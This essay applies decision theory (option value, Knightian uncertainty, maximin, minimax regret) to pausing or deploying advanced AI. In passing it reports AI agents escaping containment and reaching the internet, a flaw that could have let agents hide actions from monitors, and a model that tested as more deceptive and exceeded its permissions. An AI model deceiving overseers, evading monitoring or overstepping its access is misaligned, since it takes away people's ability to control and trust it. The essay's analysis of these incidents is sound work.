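In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. This is a good example of learning before taking a larger step, although smaller runs may not reveal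 what a larger one would produce. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring system adds 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be offline during training reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

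During this pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI acknowledges that these weaknesses let agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. It also says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

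OpenAI learned that its containment was weaker than it had thought, and it repaired the faults it found. The findings were useful, but they were mostly about containment and revealed much less about what the models would do if they found another way out. The repairs also lowered the risk, which is a benefit of waiting separate from quasi-option value. Information has quasi-option value only if it could change a decision, and it is hard to tell from outside what finding would have made OpenAI stay paused.

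Outside confirmation is also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two groups had not verified the fixes.

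OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the worked example, because test results changed the plan before release. OpenAI had intended to launch the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra is a different model from the one in the September incident.

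These faults belong in the first row of the table, since OpenAI didn't need millions of users to discover them. The model had also become less likely to leave difficult tasks unfinished. Jain described a trade-off between getting an agent to push through obstacles and keeping it within its limits, so the tests may have exposed a general problem as well as a fault in one model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression. The public accounts describe the faults but not their cause, and knowing the cause would be more useful for deciding about the next model.

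Shelving a release also preserves more options than cancelling it, because OpenAI can still release a corrected version. If it had released the original, it could not have undone whatever that version did while customers were using it.

### Model weights that anyone can download

A company that offers a model through its own website can change it or switch it off. If the company publishes the *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't recall those copies. Offering the model as a service first therefore leaves the company free to decide later whether to publish the weights, and much of what it learns from the service will apply to the published version too.

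A company that runs a model on its own servers won't see everything that could go wrong after it releases the weights. People who have the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which they can't do on the company's servers. The company can learn part of what would happen by having its own staff retrain the model before release, but they are unlikely to think of everything that thousands of strangers will try.

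Publishing weights may also be less final than it looks. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on whether the effects fade on their own and whether anyone could deliberately undo them. Publishing an ordinary model can be nearly reversible, because the model loses most of its influence once better ones replace it. But a model that can help someone do serious harm can still do so after better ones exist, unless defences have also improved, so the effects of publishing it can be permanent.

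### Institutions that come to depend on AI

A hospital becomes dependent on AI through a series of decisions. It starts by using a system to check scans, then hires fewer radiologists, and some years later has nobody left who could do the work alone. Although each step is easy to reverse at the time, the sequence as a whole is hard to reverse.

This doesn't fit either model well, because both fix in advance how reversible adoption is. In practice reversibility declines with use, so people need to discover the harm before they lose the ability to go back. If the hospital becomes dependent in three years, Gans's advice to adopt and watch is sound when the harm appears in one year, but learning from use comes too late when the harm takes five.

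The hospital can also keep its decision reversible for longer by having some radiologists stay in practice. This insurance costs money every year and may look wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong. Gans similarly favours public money for alternative technology designs while they are still unpopular, because by the time a harm appears, the dominant design may be so far ahead that nobody can switch to a safer one. He cites nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactors.

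### A pause that is hard to lift

The argument for waiting assumes that the developer can go ahead later. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* applies real options theory to regulation, and notes that governments find rules difficult to reverse and rarely repeal them. A legal pause might therefore be the irreversible option, in which case quasi-option value would count against imposing it before learning more.

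The example can include the chance that a pause becomes permanent. At a 5% risk, waiting and learning is worth 0.975 if the pause ends on time. If it never ends, the developer gets 0.88 whatever she learns. Waiting is then better than deploying now only if the chance of a permanent pause is below about 26%. At a 9% risk, that limit rises to about 67% because deploying now is worth less.

OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, so a pause that a company imposes on itself seems easy to lift, perhaps too easy, since the same company decides when it has learned enough. A pause under an international treaty could be too hard to lift, because a single government that benefits from the delay might be able to keep it in place. One remedy is a pause that lapses on a fixed date unless governments vote to renew it. This makes a permanent pause less likely, but the pause could end before researchers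 have learned anything because governments couldn't agree to extend it.

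## Knightian uncertainty and unknown unknowns

The developer who waited to learn more knew that her system was either safe or dangerous, and she put the chance of danger at 5%. Many writers on AI doubt that anyone can justify such a figure. Some also doubt that anyone could list the possible outcomes, and a person who can't list them can't say what she hopes to learn by waiting.

### Whether every uncertainty has a number

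Knight's 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* set out to explain why some businesses make a profit. He observed that a champagne maker loses a fairly steady share of its bottles to bursting, so it can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. Entering a new market is different, because nobody has a large group of similar decisions to estimate the chance of loss from. No insurer will cover a loss of that kind, and Knight thought profit was the reward for bearing it.

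The economist John Maynard Keynes took a related view in *A Treatise on Probability*, published the same year. He thought that evidence sometimes supports no numerical probability, and that people sometimes can't even say which of two things is more likely. In 1937 he wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in a 1926 essay that people's choices reveal their probabilities anyway. Suppose the developer can win £1,000 either if her system passes its next audit or if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100. She will choose the bag if 99 of the balls are red and the audit if only one is. If she switches at 80 red balls, her probability that the system passes is 80%. The statistician Leonard Savage built a full theory on this idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that anyone whose choices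 meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if she had a single probability for every outcome and maximised expected value. On this view, a developer who deploys in the simple example shows that she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% or less, even if she says she has no idea.

But consistent people can be badly informed. Given the same evidence, one developer might switch at 20 red balls and another at 95 without either breaking Savage's conditions. Knight could accept that everybody would name a figure if forced to bet, and still deny that the evidence supports one figure over another. Savage's theory is also limited to settings in which the decision maker has a complete list of what might be true. Dominitz and Manski point out that he called such a setting a "small world".

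The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty in 2024 against the standard view in economics. A regulator may know that an action could lead to any of five bad outcomes and know almost nothing about how likely each one is. Sunstein thinks regulators may be in this position with AI. The distinction arguably matters more to a regulator than to a gambler, because a regulator has to justify her decision to the people it affects, and her own willingness to bet at certain odds is a weak justification. Sunstein doesn't conclude that regulators should always guard against the worst case, since doing so can be very costly and can create uncertain risks of its own.

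### Whether extinction estimates can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a similar doubt about AI in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI the way an insurer does, by counting past accidents, because nothing in the past resembles advanced AI closely enough. Engineers can calculate some risks from a well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory of how AI would cause extinction. That leaves personal judgement, and they regard a number based only on judgement as a guess that looks more precise than it is.

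Asking forecasters with good records doesn't solve this, because nobody can tell who is good at forecasting very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If none of the events happens, the second forecaster looks better, but there was a 37% chance of that result even if the first was right. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to score, because nobody would be alive to score them if it happened.

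*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers this kind of objection with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise, disputed probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgements, and they can't avoid this when doing nothing is itself one of the options. The comparison is a bit generous to AI forecasters, because the Challenger engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights. But a developer who refuses to name a probability still has to decide whether to deploy.

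The same paper considers the worry that people could justify forbidding anything by imagining a large enough disaster, however improbable. It answers that the probabilities claimed for AI disasters are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably not accept that answer, since they distrust those probabilities.

Unreliable estimates are a reason to prefer policies that would be worthwhile across their whole range, even if the risk is negligible. Better security at AI companies is a good candidate, because it also protects against ordinary theft. It is harder to decide whether to proceed or hold off, because some estimates are above the 10% threshold and others are below it. Low estimates are unreliable too, so someone who dismisses 33% as a guess can't rely on 0.1%.

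However, a number can be useful without being a prediction. Growiec and Prettner call estimating the probability of doom "daunting" and describe their own figures as rough guesses, only vaguely linked to what experts say. They use the figures to calculate how much a society should pay to remove a risk of that size, not to make a forecast. This seems a reasonable use of a guess, provided that nobody later cites the guess as a finding.

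### What Cowen and Alexander disagreed about

Cowen (2023) thinks pessimists go wrong before they put a number on the risk. Because it is easier to destroy than to create, a story in which everything ends takes much less detail to tell than one in which society holds together. Someone who tries to reason about the future from a blank slate will therefore become more pessimistic the longer she goes on, and may mistake this for foresight. Cowen advises against arguing on those terms. He may be right about how people talk themselves into a belief, and Alexander doesn't really answer him on this. But destruction may also be easier to describe because there are more ways for it to happen.

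Cowen then considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the old stasis is ending anyway. He would rather ask whether society at least gets something in return for the upheaval, and he expects it to get a lot, including intelligence that anyone can use and help with other existential risks.

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers three ways the argument might get from uncertainty to safety. One is that hardly anything threatens to wipe out humanity, so people should assume AI won't unless they have strong evidence. Alexander answers that the base rate depends on what AI is an example of. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture and none has killed everybody, which suggests a rate of about 0%. But he also counts about a dozen times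 that a more intelligent human species replaced the one it came from, which suggests a rate of about 100%. Neither comparison is very good, because inventions like the plough had no aims of their own, and *Homo habilis* couldn't test *Homo erectus* in advance the way developers can test an AI before releasing it.

Another version counts scenarios, but scenarios differ in how specific they are as well as in how likely they are. In Alexander's starship example, "the aliens want to study us" covers many more possibilities than a story in which their religion obliges them to hand out gingerbread every 555 galactic years. Cowen's claim that every specific scenario is unlikely has the same weakness, because extinction covers many specific scenarios. Similarly, a power cut at some point in the next ten years is plausible even though one at 3.15 next Tuesday is very unlikely.

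The remaining version of the argument is that people should assume a danger doesn't exist until someone proves it does. Alexander compares this to doctors saying early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

None of these replies deals with stasis. Alexander quotes Cowen's remark about distant possibilities and then "we should take the plunge", skipping the paragraphs in between that make the point about stasis. He does make fun of Cowen's separate closing claim that American society was designed for taking plunges, because he thinks it was designed to strangle innovation.

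The omission could matter even on Alexander's own figures. In the simple example, holding off is worth 0.9. But if the world is about to become much more dangerous or chaotic whatever anyone does about AI, and AI would help, holding off might be worth only 0.6. The risk threshold for holding off would then rise from 10% to 40%. A person who put the risk at 33% should then proceed.

Cowen says society may well gain nothing by holding off, but this is itself a prediction about the long-term future, which he thinks nobody can make. The end of stasis also doesn't make every way forward equally good, and society can still choose among them. Cowen seems to accept some of this in practice, because he supports work on AI alignment and has funded some of it. That only makes sense if people know enough about the danger to tell which research might reduce it.

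### Why ignorance does not mean 50%

Alexander also argues that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives a different figure can't claim to be working from uncertainty alone.

The rule behind the 50% is the *principle of indifference*, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Keynes named it in 1921 and explained what was wrong with it. A person who knows nothing about a book's colour might reason that it is either red or not red, so the chance of red is 50%. The same reasoning gives 50% for black and 50% for blue, which adds up to 150%.

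If every listed outcome is assigned the same probability, the probability of extinction from AI depends on how the outcomes are divided. It is 50% if the list is "extinction or no extinction", but 25% if the list is "extinction, permanent loss of control, a troubled century or a flourishing one". Alexander's objection to counting a hundred scenarios applies equally to counting two.

It doesn't help to apply the principle to the probability itself, because two people who could both say they know nothing about p can still reach different decisions. Suppose one treats every value of p from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Her average is 50%, so in the simple example she holds off. The other doesn't know even the order of magnitude, so he gives equal weight to each tenfold range from one in a million to 100%. He thinks p is as likely to be between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between 10%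 and 100%. His average is about 7%, so he proceeds.

Alexander is therefore right that Cowen can't derive a low probability from ignorance, but nobody can derive 50% from it either. This is hard to see in the bloxor example because the words are meaningless, so nobody can think of another way to divide up the possibilities. But people know what extinction is, and they can think of ways AI might or might not cause it.

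### Indifference across several safeguards

The problem becomes worse when a catastrophe has to get past several safeguards. In "AI Survival Stories", the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways in which humanity might avoid destruction by AI. A scientific barrier might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, the AI might have goals that keep it from destroying humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable any AI that aims to do so. Destruction requires all four to fail:

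P(destruction) = P(no barrier) × P(no ban, if no barrier) × P(bad goals, if neither) × P(oversight fails, if all of these)

A person who is indifferent about whether each of the four safeguards would work gives each one a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones fail. The probability of destruction is then 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even an indifferent person should give a higher figure. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI has good goals. Grossi therefore splits the original 50% chance that oversight works equally between methods that depend on well-behaved AI and methods that don't. Oversight matters only if the AI has bad goals, and in that case the first kind of method fails, which leaves a 25% chance that oversight works. The probability of destruction then rises from 6.25% to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5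 × 0.75, or 9.375%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) He then adds a third kind of oversight, banning the research, and reaches 10.4%.

If the developer in the simple example used these figures as her risk, the last step would take her past the 10% threshold. But the increase depends on which safeguard Grossi chose to split. A scientific barrier could come from a shortage of chips, electricity or data, or from the limits of the algorithms. If each of these has an independent 50% chance of stopping progress, the chance that none of them does is 6.25%, and the probability of destruction falls to about 0.8%. Grossi's point that safeguards can fail together is important, but it comes from knowledge about AI rather than from indifference.

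Grossi finds similar instability when he adds a catch-all for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If the catch-all has a 50% chance of working, the original 6.25% risk of destruction falls to about 3.1%. If it contains four separate survival stories with a 50% chance each, the risk falls to 0.39%. He concludes that nobody has a sensible basis for giving the catch-all a probability or even a range, and that the same is probably true of the risk of destruction.

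The philosopher Leonard Dung is more optimistic about narrowing the range. A list of ways to survive tends to overstate the risk, because it may leave some out. For example, it might omit the possibility that many powerful AI systems with bad goals would prevent one another from taking over. A list of ways in which AI could destroy humanity tends to understate the risk for the same reason. Dung suggests making both lists and treating the resulting estimates as a ceiling and a floor. If the floor is above the ceiling, at least one estimate is wrong.

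The ceiling is only as accurate as the estimates for the survival stories on the list. Someone who overlooks that two safeguards can fail together may set it too low. Honest estimates might also put the floor at 1% and the ceiling at 60%, which wouldn't help a developer whose threshold is 10%.

### Possibilities that nobody has described

Sinclair-Desgagné (2023), in *Mining for Unknown Unknowns*, defines unknown unknowns as relevant future contingencies that nobody has described beforehand, and proposes a mathematical framework for directing the search for them. Similarly, a security team could list the features of past incidents and look for combinations that haven't occurred yet. Such a search might have identified the possibility that isolated AI agents could find a way to communicate before any of them did. But nobody can know when the search is complete.

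Unknown unknowns are awkward to reason about, because anyone who can name a possibility is already aware of it. Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, show that in the standard logical models a person can't believe that there is something she is unaware of. They argue that she can still have good grounds to suspect it, based on her own experience and on what other people have overlooked. A builder who found something unexpected in each of the last ten houses should leave room in the budget for the eleventh, even if he can't say what he will find there.

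Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, apply this to a planner who has to approve or reject a project. She knows that it could do some minor damage, but she hasn't thought of a hazard that would do major damage. She can pay for a study that would reveal the hazard if it exists. She would conclude from an ordinary calculation that the study isn't worth paying for, because she would approve the project under every possibility she has in mind. As far as she can tell, no result could change her decision.

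The calculation of quasi-option value also leaves out unknown unknowns, because it counts only what a developer would gain by acting on news she can already imagine.

Suppose the project brings a benefit of 10 and has a 25% chance of doing 20 of damage, so its expected value is 5. If the hidden hazard exists, the damage would be 200 and the expected value would be −40. The study costs 1. The table uses these invented numbers to show the expected value of each choice.

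| Chance that the hidden hazard exists | Approve without a study | Study, then decide | Reject without a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.55 | 3.95 | 0 |
| 5% | 2.75 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 50% | −17.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | −35.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The planner can't draw up this table because she doesn't know what the hazard is, let alone how likely it is. An outsider who knew about the hazard could, and Grant and Quiggin judge a rule of thumb by how well it would do from that outsider's point of view. They start with a strict rule that excludes any strategy open to unfavourable surprises if a secure option exists. Rejecting the project is secure, so the planner rejects it. Rejection beats approval without a study only if the hazard is fairly likely (above about 11% with these numbers).

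The strict rule even excludes the study, because a planner who pays for it and then finds a hazard ends up slightly worse off than if she had rejected the project at once. Grant and Quiggin find this perverse and prefer a milder rule, which allows a risky strategy if the planner can add a fallback that limits the damage. That rule favours the study, which is best or close to best in every row of the table.

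The AI equivalent is to test a system thoroughly and be willing to shelve it. OpenAI's search for ways out of its own research environments was a study of this kind. In Grant and Quiggin's example, the study always reveals the hazard, but a test of an AI system may miss it.

### Putting the residual state into the calculation

Dominitz and Manski try to include the unknown possibilities in the calculation. They give every state, including the residual state, a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, which measures how far the decision maker counts it as a possibility. The term comes from fuzzy set theory, in which something can partly belong to a set. Degrees of membership don't have to add up to 1, so a person can take one possibility more seriously without taking the others less seriously.

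A study of American monetary policy shows why Dominitz and Manski want a residual state. It modelled the central bank from 1960 onwards as averaging over three economic theories, and gave two of them a starting probability of 1% each because economists had not yet developed them. Dominitz and Manski think those two theories would have fitted better in a residual state, since nobody in 1959 could have described them.

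Nobody knows how good either option would be in the residual state. Dominitz and Manski therefore set limits on the *difference* between the options. Suppose proceeding is the better option in the known states. The developer should still hold off if:

membership of residual state × least advantage of holding off there ≥ weighted advantage of proceeding in known states

In the simple example, suppose she gives the safe state a membership of 1 and the dangerous state 0.05. Proceeding is better by 0.1 if the system is safe and worse by 0.9 if it is dangerous, so its weighted advantage is 1 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.055. She gives the residual state a membership of 0.2 and thinks that holding off would be better there by at least 0.3. The weighted advantage of holding off in that state is then at least 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06, which is slightly more than 0.055, so she should hold off.

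If she can be sure of an advantage of only 0.1 in the residual state, holding off gets 0.02 and no longer wins. That doesn't mean she should proceed, because the advantage could be as large as 0.9, which would give holding off 0.18. Between those limits the method doesn't rank the two options, and she has to use a different rule.

One objection is that a degree of membership is really a probability. Dividing the residual state's 0.2 by the total of 1.25 gives 16%, which looks a lot like one. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that this version of their method is equivalent to using ordinary probabilities when there is no residual state and the total is finite. They also admit that people may struggle to give the residual state a degree of membership, and they plan to find out whether real decision makers find the concept useful.

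The condition is still useful because it shows that an argument for caution from unknown unknowns assumes that they favour holding off. If some outcome that nobody has described could favour proceeding, the least advantage of holding off is negative, and the condition can't hold however seriously the developer takes the residual state. Anyone who makes the argument therefore needs some reason to believe the assumption.

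### Whether surprises from AI would be mostly bad

Grant and Quiggin argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only known risks will make the less familiar option look better than it is.

One reason to expect unpleasant surprises is that working systems are easier to break by accident than to improve. Changing a few characters of a computer program at random will probably break it. Hospitals and power grids can tolerate more change, but they also rely on many things staying as they are. Cowen's remark that it is easier to destroy than to create supports this, although he uses it to explain why pessimists are too gloomy. People don't adopt AI at random, though, and they tend to keep only the uses that help them.

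Developers also have a strong incentive to think of benefits in advance, because benefits attract customers, so the possibilities they miss might include more harms than benefits. But many researchers now make a career of thinking about harms, and inventors often miss the best uses of their own work. Grossi mentions that the steam engine began mainly as a way to pump water out of mines, and that Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones. These examples are a biased sample, however, because people are more likely to tell such stories about inventions that turned out well.

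A more specific argument concerns AI systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Such a system will tend to succeed by routes nobody thought to block, because the developers have blocked the obvious ones. That is a reason to expect its surprises to be bad, as when OpenAI's agents got around the arrangements meant to keep them apart. This argument is the most convincing of the three, but it depends on the system's aims, since a system really aimed at curing cancer would be just as good at finding treatments nobody had thought of.

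Bad surprises can justify caution even if they are less common than good ones. Suppose three surprises in four are good and add 0.2, while the fourth is bad and subtracts 0.9. The average effect is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.9, or −0.075. Many good surprises would also still be available after a delay. If AI has a valuable use that nobody has imagined, people can discover it a year later, although those who die in the meantime will miss it.

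Holding off can bring surprises too. Grossi describes a scenario in which an accident frightens people into restricting AI, and research loses its funding. Somebody builds a powerful system anyway, mostly by having AI improve itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date. He thinks something similar may have happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that might have produced safer reactors. The scenario is speculative, but no more so than many used to argue for caution.

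Grant and Quiggin's rules apply only if the decision maker has a secure option. Cowen's claim that stasis is not possible implies that she doesn't have one. How far he is right depends on the kind of delay. A company that postpones one model for three months while its competitors carry on has a good idea of what will happen in the meantime. Nobody has a good idea of what would happen during a thirty-year worldwide ban, so unknown unknowns are a reason against the ban as well as against the technology.

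## Maximin and minimax regret

A developer who distrusts every estimate of the risk still has to decide whether to deploy. Two rules let her decide without assigning probabilities. *Maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, picks the option whose worst case is least bad. *Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed a year later while reviewing Wald's work, picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest.

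Regret here means how much worse an option does than the best option would have done in the same circumstances. Dominitz and Manski's *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes an option's maximum regret as its greatest distance from the best choice.

The two rules can lead to different choices even about whether to insure a phone. Suppose that £50 of insurance would cover an £80 repair. The most the owner can lose is £50 with the insurance and £80 without it, so under maximin she buys it. But if she buys it and the phone survives, she is £50 worse off than if she hadn't. If she doesn't buy it and the phone breaks, she is only £30 worse off than if she had, so under minimax regret she doesn't buy it.

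### What counts as a case

Under maximin, a developer who considers only whether the system is safe or dangerous holds off, however small the risk. Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin) is a less drastic version for a developer who thinks the probability of catastrophe lies within some range. She calculates each option's expected value at every probability in the range and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) lists Γ-maximin with maximin and minimax regret among the conservative rules that express precaution.

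Suppose the evidence shows only that the probability is between 0% and 15%. Proceeding is worth 1 if the probability is 0% and 0.85 if it is 15%, while holding off is worth 0.9 throughout the range. Under maximin, the developer compares the worst cases, 0.85 and 0.9, and holds off, because 15% is above the 10% threshold. Under minimax regret, she compares how far each choice could fall short of the better one. Proceeding falls short by 0.05 if the probability is 15%, and holding off falls short by 0.1 if it is 0%, so she proceeds.

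### The midpoint rule

In 2018, the economist Charles Manski worked out the general result for a clinician choosing between surveillance, which corresponds to proceeding, and aggressive treatment, which corresponds to holding off. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a woman at risk of breast cancer, who may have to choose between regular mammograms and a preventive mastectomy.

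Write t for the threshold probability, and low and high for the ends of the range, with t somewhere between them. On a scale from 0 to 1:

largest regret from proceeding = high − t

largest regret from holding off = t − low

Proceeding has the smaller of the two when high − t is less than t − low. Rearranging gives:

proceed if (low + high) / 2 < t

So Dominitz and Manski's clinician only has to compare the midpoint of her range with the threshold. In the AI example, the midpoint is 7.5%, which is below 10%.

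Someone who maximised expected value and whose average probability was 7.5% would make the same choice. So a developer who adopts minimax regret because she refuses to name a probability still acts as if she had named one. Her choice also depends entirely on the ends of the range, which are usually what people know least about. She proceeds if the range is 0% to 15% and holds off if it is 0% to 25%, even if most of the evidence points to 1%.

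Minimax regret gives a different answer if the decision maker may leave the choice to chance. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that, with two options and neither better in every case, she should always randomise. With a range of 0% to 15%, the developer should proceed with probability two thirds, which cuts her largest regret from 0.05 to about 0.033. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, points out that minimax regret similarly favours diversifying when a decision can be divided. A health planner, for example, can give different treatments to different patients, so that a mistake harms only some of them. Diversifying doesn't help much with extinction, because a developer who deploys a dangerous system to two thirds of her customers still puts everybody at risk.

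### Wider ranges and larger gains

The table applies both rules to wider ranges, and then to Bostrom's life expectancies, where a successful launch gives 1,400 years and never launching gives 40.

| Values and range of risk | Worst value of proceeding | Value of holding off | Largest regret from proceeding | Largest regret from holding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example, 0% to 15% | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
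| Simple example, 0% to 100% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Bostrom's values, 0% to 100% | 0 years | 40 years | 40 years | 1,360 years |

If the developer in the simple example knows nothing about the risk, she holds off under both rules. On Bostrom's values, an equally ignorant developer still holds off under maximin. Under minimax regret she launches, because the 50% midpoint is far below the 97% threshold. She would launch under minimax regret even if she knew the risk was between 95% and 98%. Stewart's description of minimax regret as a conservative rule doesn't fit this case.

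The two rules can lead to different choices because minimax regret counts the gains that a cautious person gives up, while maximin ignores them. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the largest regret from never launching would fall to 20 years, and under minimax regret people should hold off. Under maximin they should hold off whether success brings 60 years, 1,400 or a million.

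However, regret counts only the gains included in the values assigned to outcomes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses minimax regret to choose how much computing power should go to research and to safety under 13 different assumptions about the technology. It measures regret only in percentage points of catastrophe probability. Lost benefits enter the model as fixed limits, including a maximum delay of 12 months. Delay within that limit adds nothing to regret, so setting the limit already involves a judgement about how much delay is acceptable.

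### The case for maximin in special circumstances

The political philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he insisted that maximin as a principle of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and said that his reasons for the principle did not depend on the rule.

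Rawls recommended maximin only in special circumstances. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out Rawls's three conditions: the chooser can't assign probabilities, or has very little confidence in them; she cares very little about anything she might gain beyond what maximin guarantees her; and the options she would reject have outcomes she could hardly accept. Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when a situation met all three conditions to the highest degree.

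In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a "core precautionary principle", under which people should take precautions against the worst case whenever all three hold. He illustrated it with a choice between two gambles. In one, a person either wins $100 or is shot. In the other, she wins $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. If she has no idea of the probabilities, it would be foolhardy to risk her life for an extra $50. Gardiner added that the threat has to be realistic.

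He argued that climate change and genetically modified crops both plausibly meet the conditions. Sunstein replies that a government can't care "very little" about what it would lose by following maximin on climate change, since much higher energy prices would probably increase poverty and unemployment. He also thinks the example of modified crops has become less convincing over time, which should worry anyone applying the same argument to a new technology. *There is no core to precaution* argues more generally that no single rule or formula can capture what people mean by precaution.

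In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) considers maximin generally bad for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he lists four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, expected value alone may justify removing the worst case, so a regulator wouldn't need maximin. A third involves fat tails, which can also change expected value. The regulator clearly needs a rule other than expected value only in the fourth, Knightian uncertainty.

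In the 2024 article, Sunstein says that maximin makes most sense for a regulator under such uncertainty when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and avoiding the worst case doesn't cost much. He imagines a new technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, but a regulator who doesn't regard $10 million as a serious loss could reasonably allow the technology. Minimax regret formalises much the same comparison, because a mistaken ban would cost $2 billion and a mistaken approval only $10 million.

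### Whether AI meets the conditions

AI comes fairly close to meeting the condition that probabilities are unknown, although Sunstein thinks total ignorance of probabilities is rare and regulators can usually give at least a range. In the simple example, a developer whose range is 1% to 5% should proceed under every rule discussed so far except the version of maximin based only on outcomes.

Extinction meets the condition that people could hardly accept the outcome, but an expensive break-in at another company does not. The condition therefore limits the argument to systems that might realistically cause something far worse than the accidents of 2026.

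The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. How much people would lose depends on what they give up and for how long. If a company postpones a slightly better coding assistant by three months, its customers can keep using the old one. If Bostrom is right about ageing, a permanent ban on superintelligence could deprive people of centuries of life.

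The conditions also tend to be hard to meet together. A system capable enough to threaten humanity is probably capable enough to do a lot of good, so the systems that best meet the condition about unacceptable outcomes are likely to be the worst fit for the condition about gains. A cautious person could reply that narrower systems, such as ones built only for medical research, might deliver most of the benefits without the danger. If so, she would lose much less by giving up the dangerous systems, and Rawls's conditions would fit her choice much better. Whether narrow systems can do this is an open technical question.

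She could also relax the condition. In discussing climate change, Gardiner called the costs of precaution manageable, especially compared with the potential damage. That is a weaker claim than saying people care little about those costs. On the earlier estimate, a year's delay in curing ageing is less than 1% as bad as the death of everybody alive, so it might meet this weaker condition. But anyone who compares the two losses this way has in effect calculated a threshold probability, and it then matters a lot whether the risk exceeds that threshold.

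Even if AI met all three conditions, maximin might add very little. Sunstein discusses the objection that the argument becomes trivial, because anybody would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Suppose that holding off is worth 0.999 instead of 0.9. The threshold is then 0.1%, and a developer who thinks the risk is 1% should hold off on expected value alone. Maximin's recommendation differs from that of expected value mainly when caution means giving up a lot, and Rawls's condition about gains excludes those cases.

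### Remote possibilities

The economist John Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his best-known example, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or a much better one in Chicago, but she would have to fly to Chicago and the plane might crash. Under maximin she should take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is.

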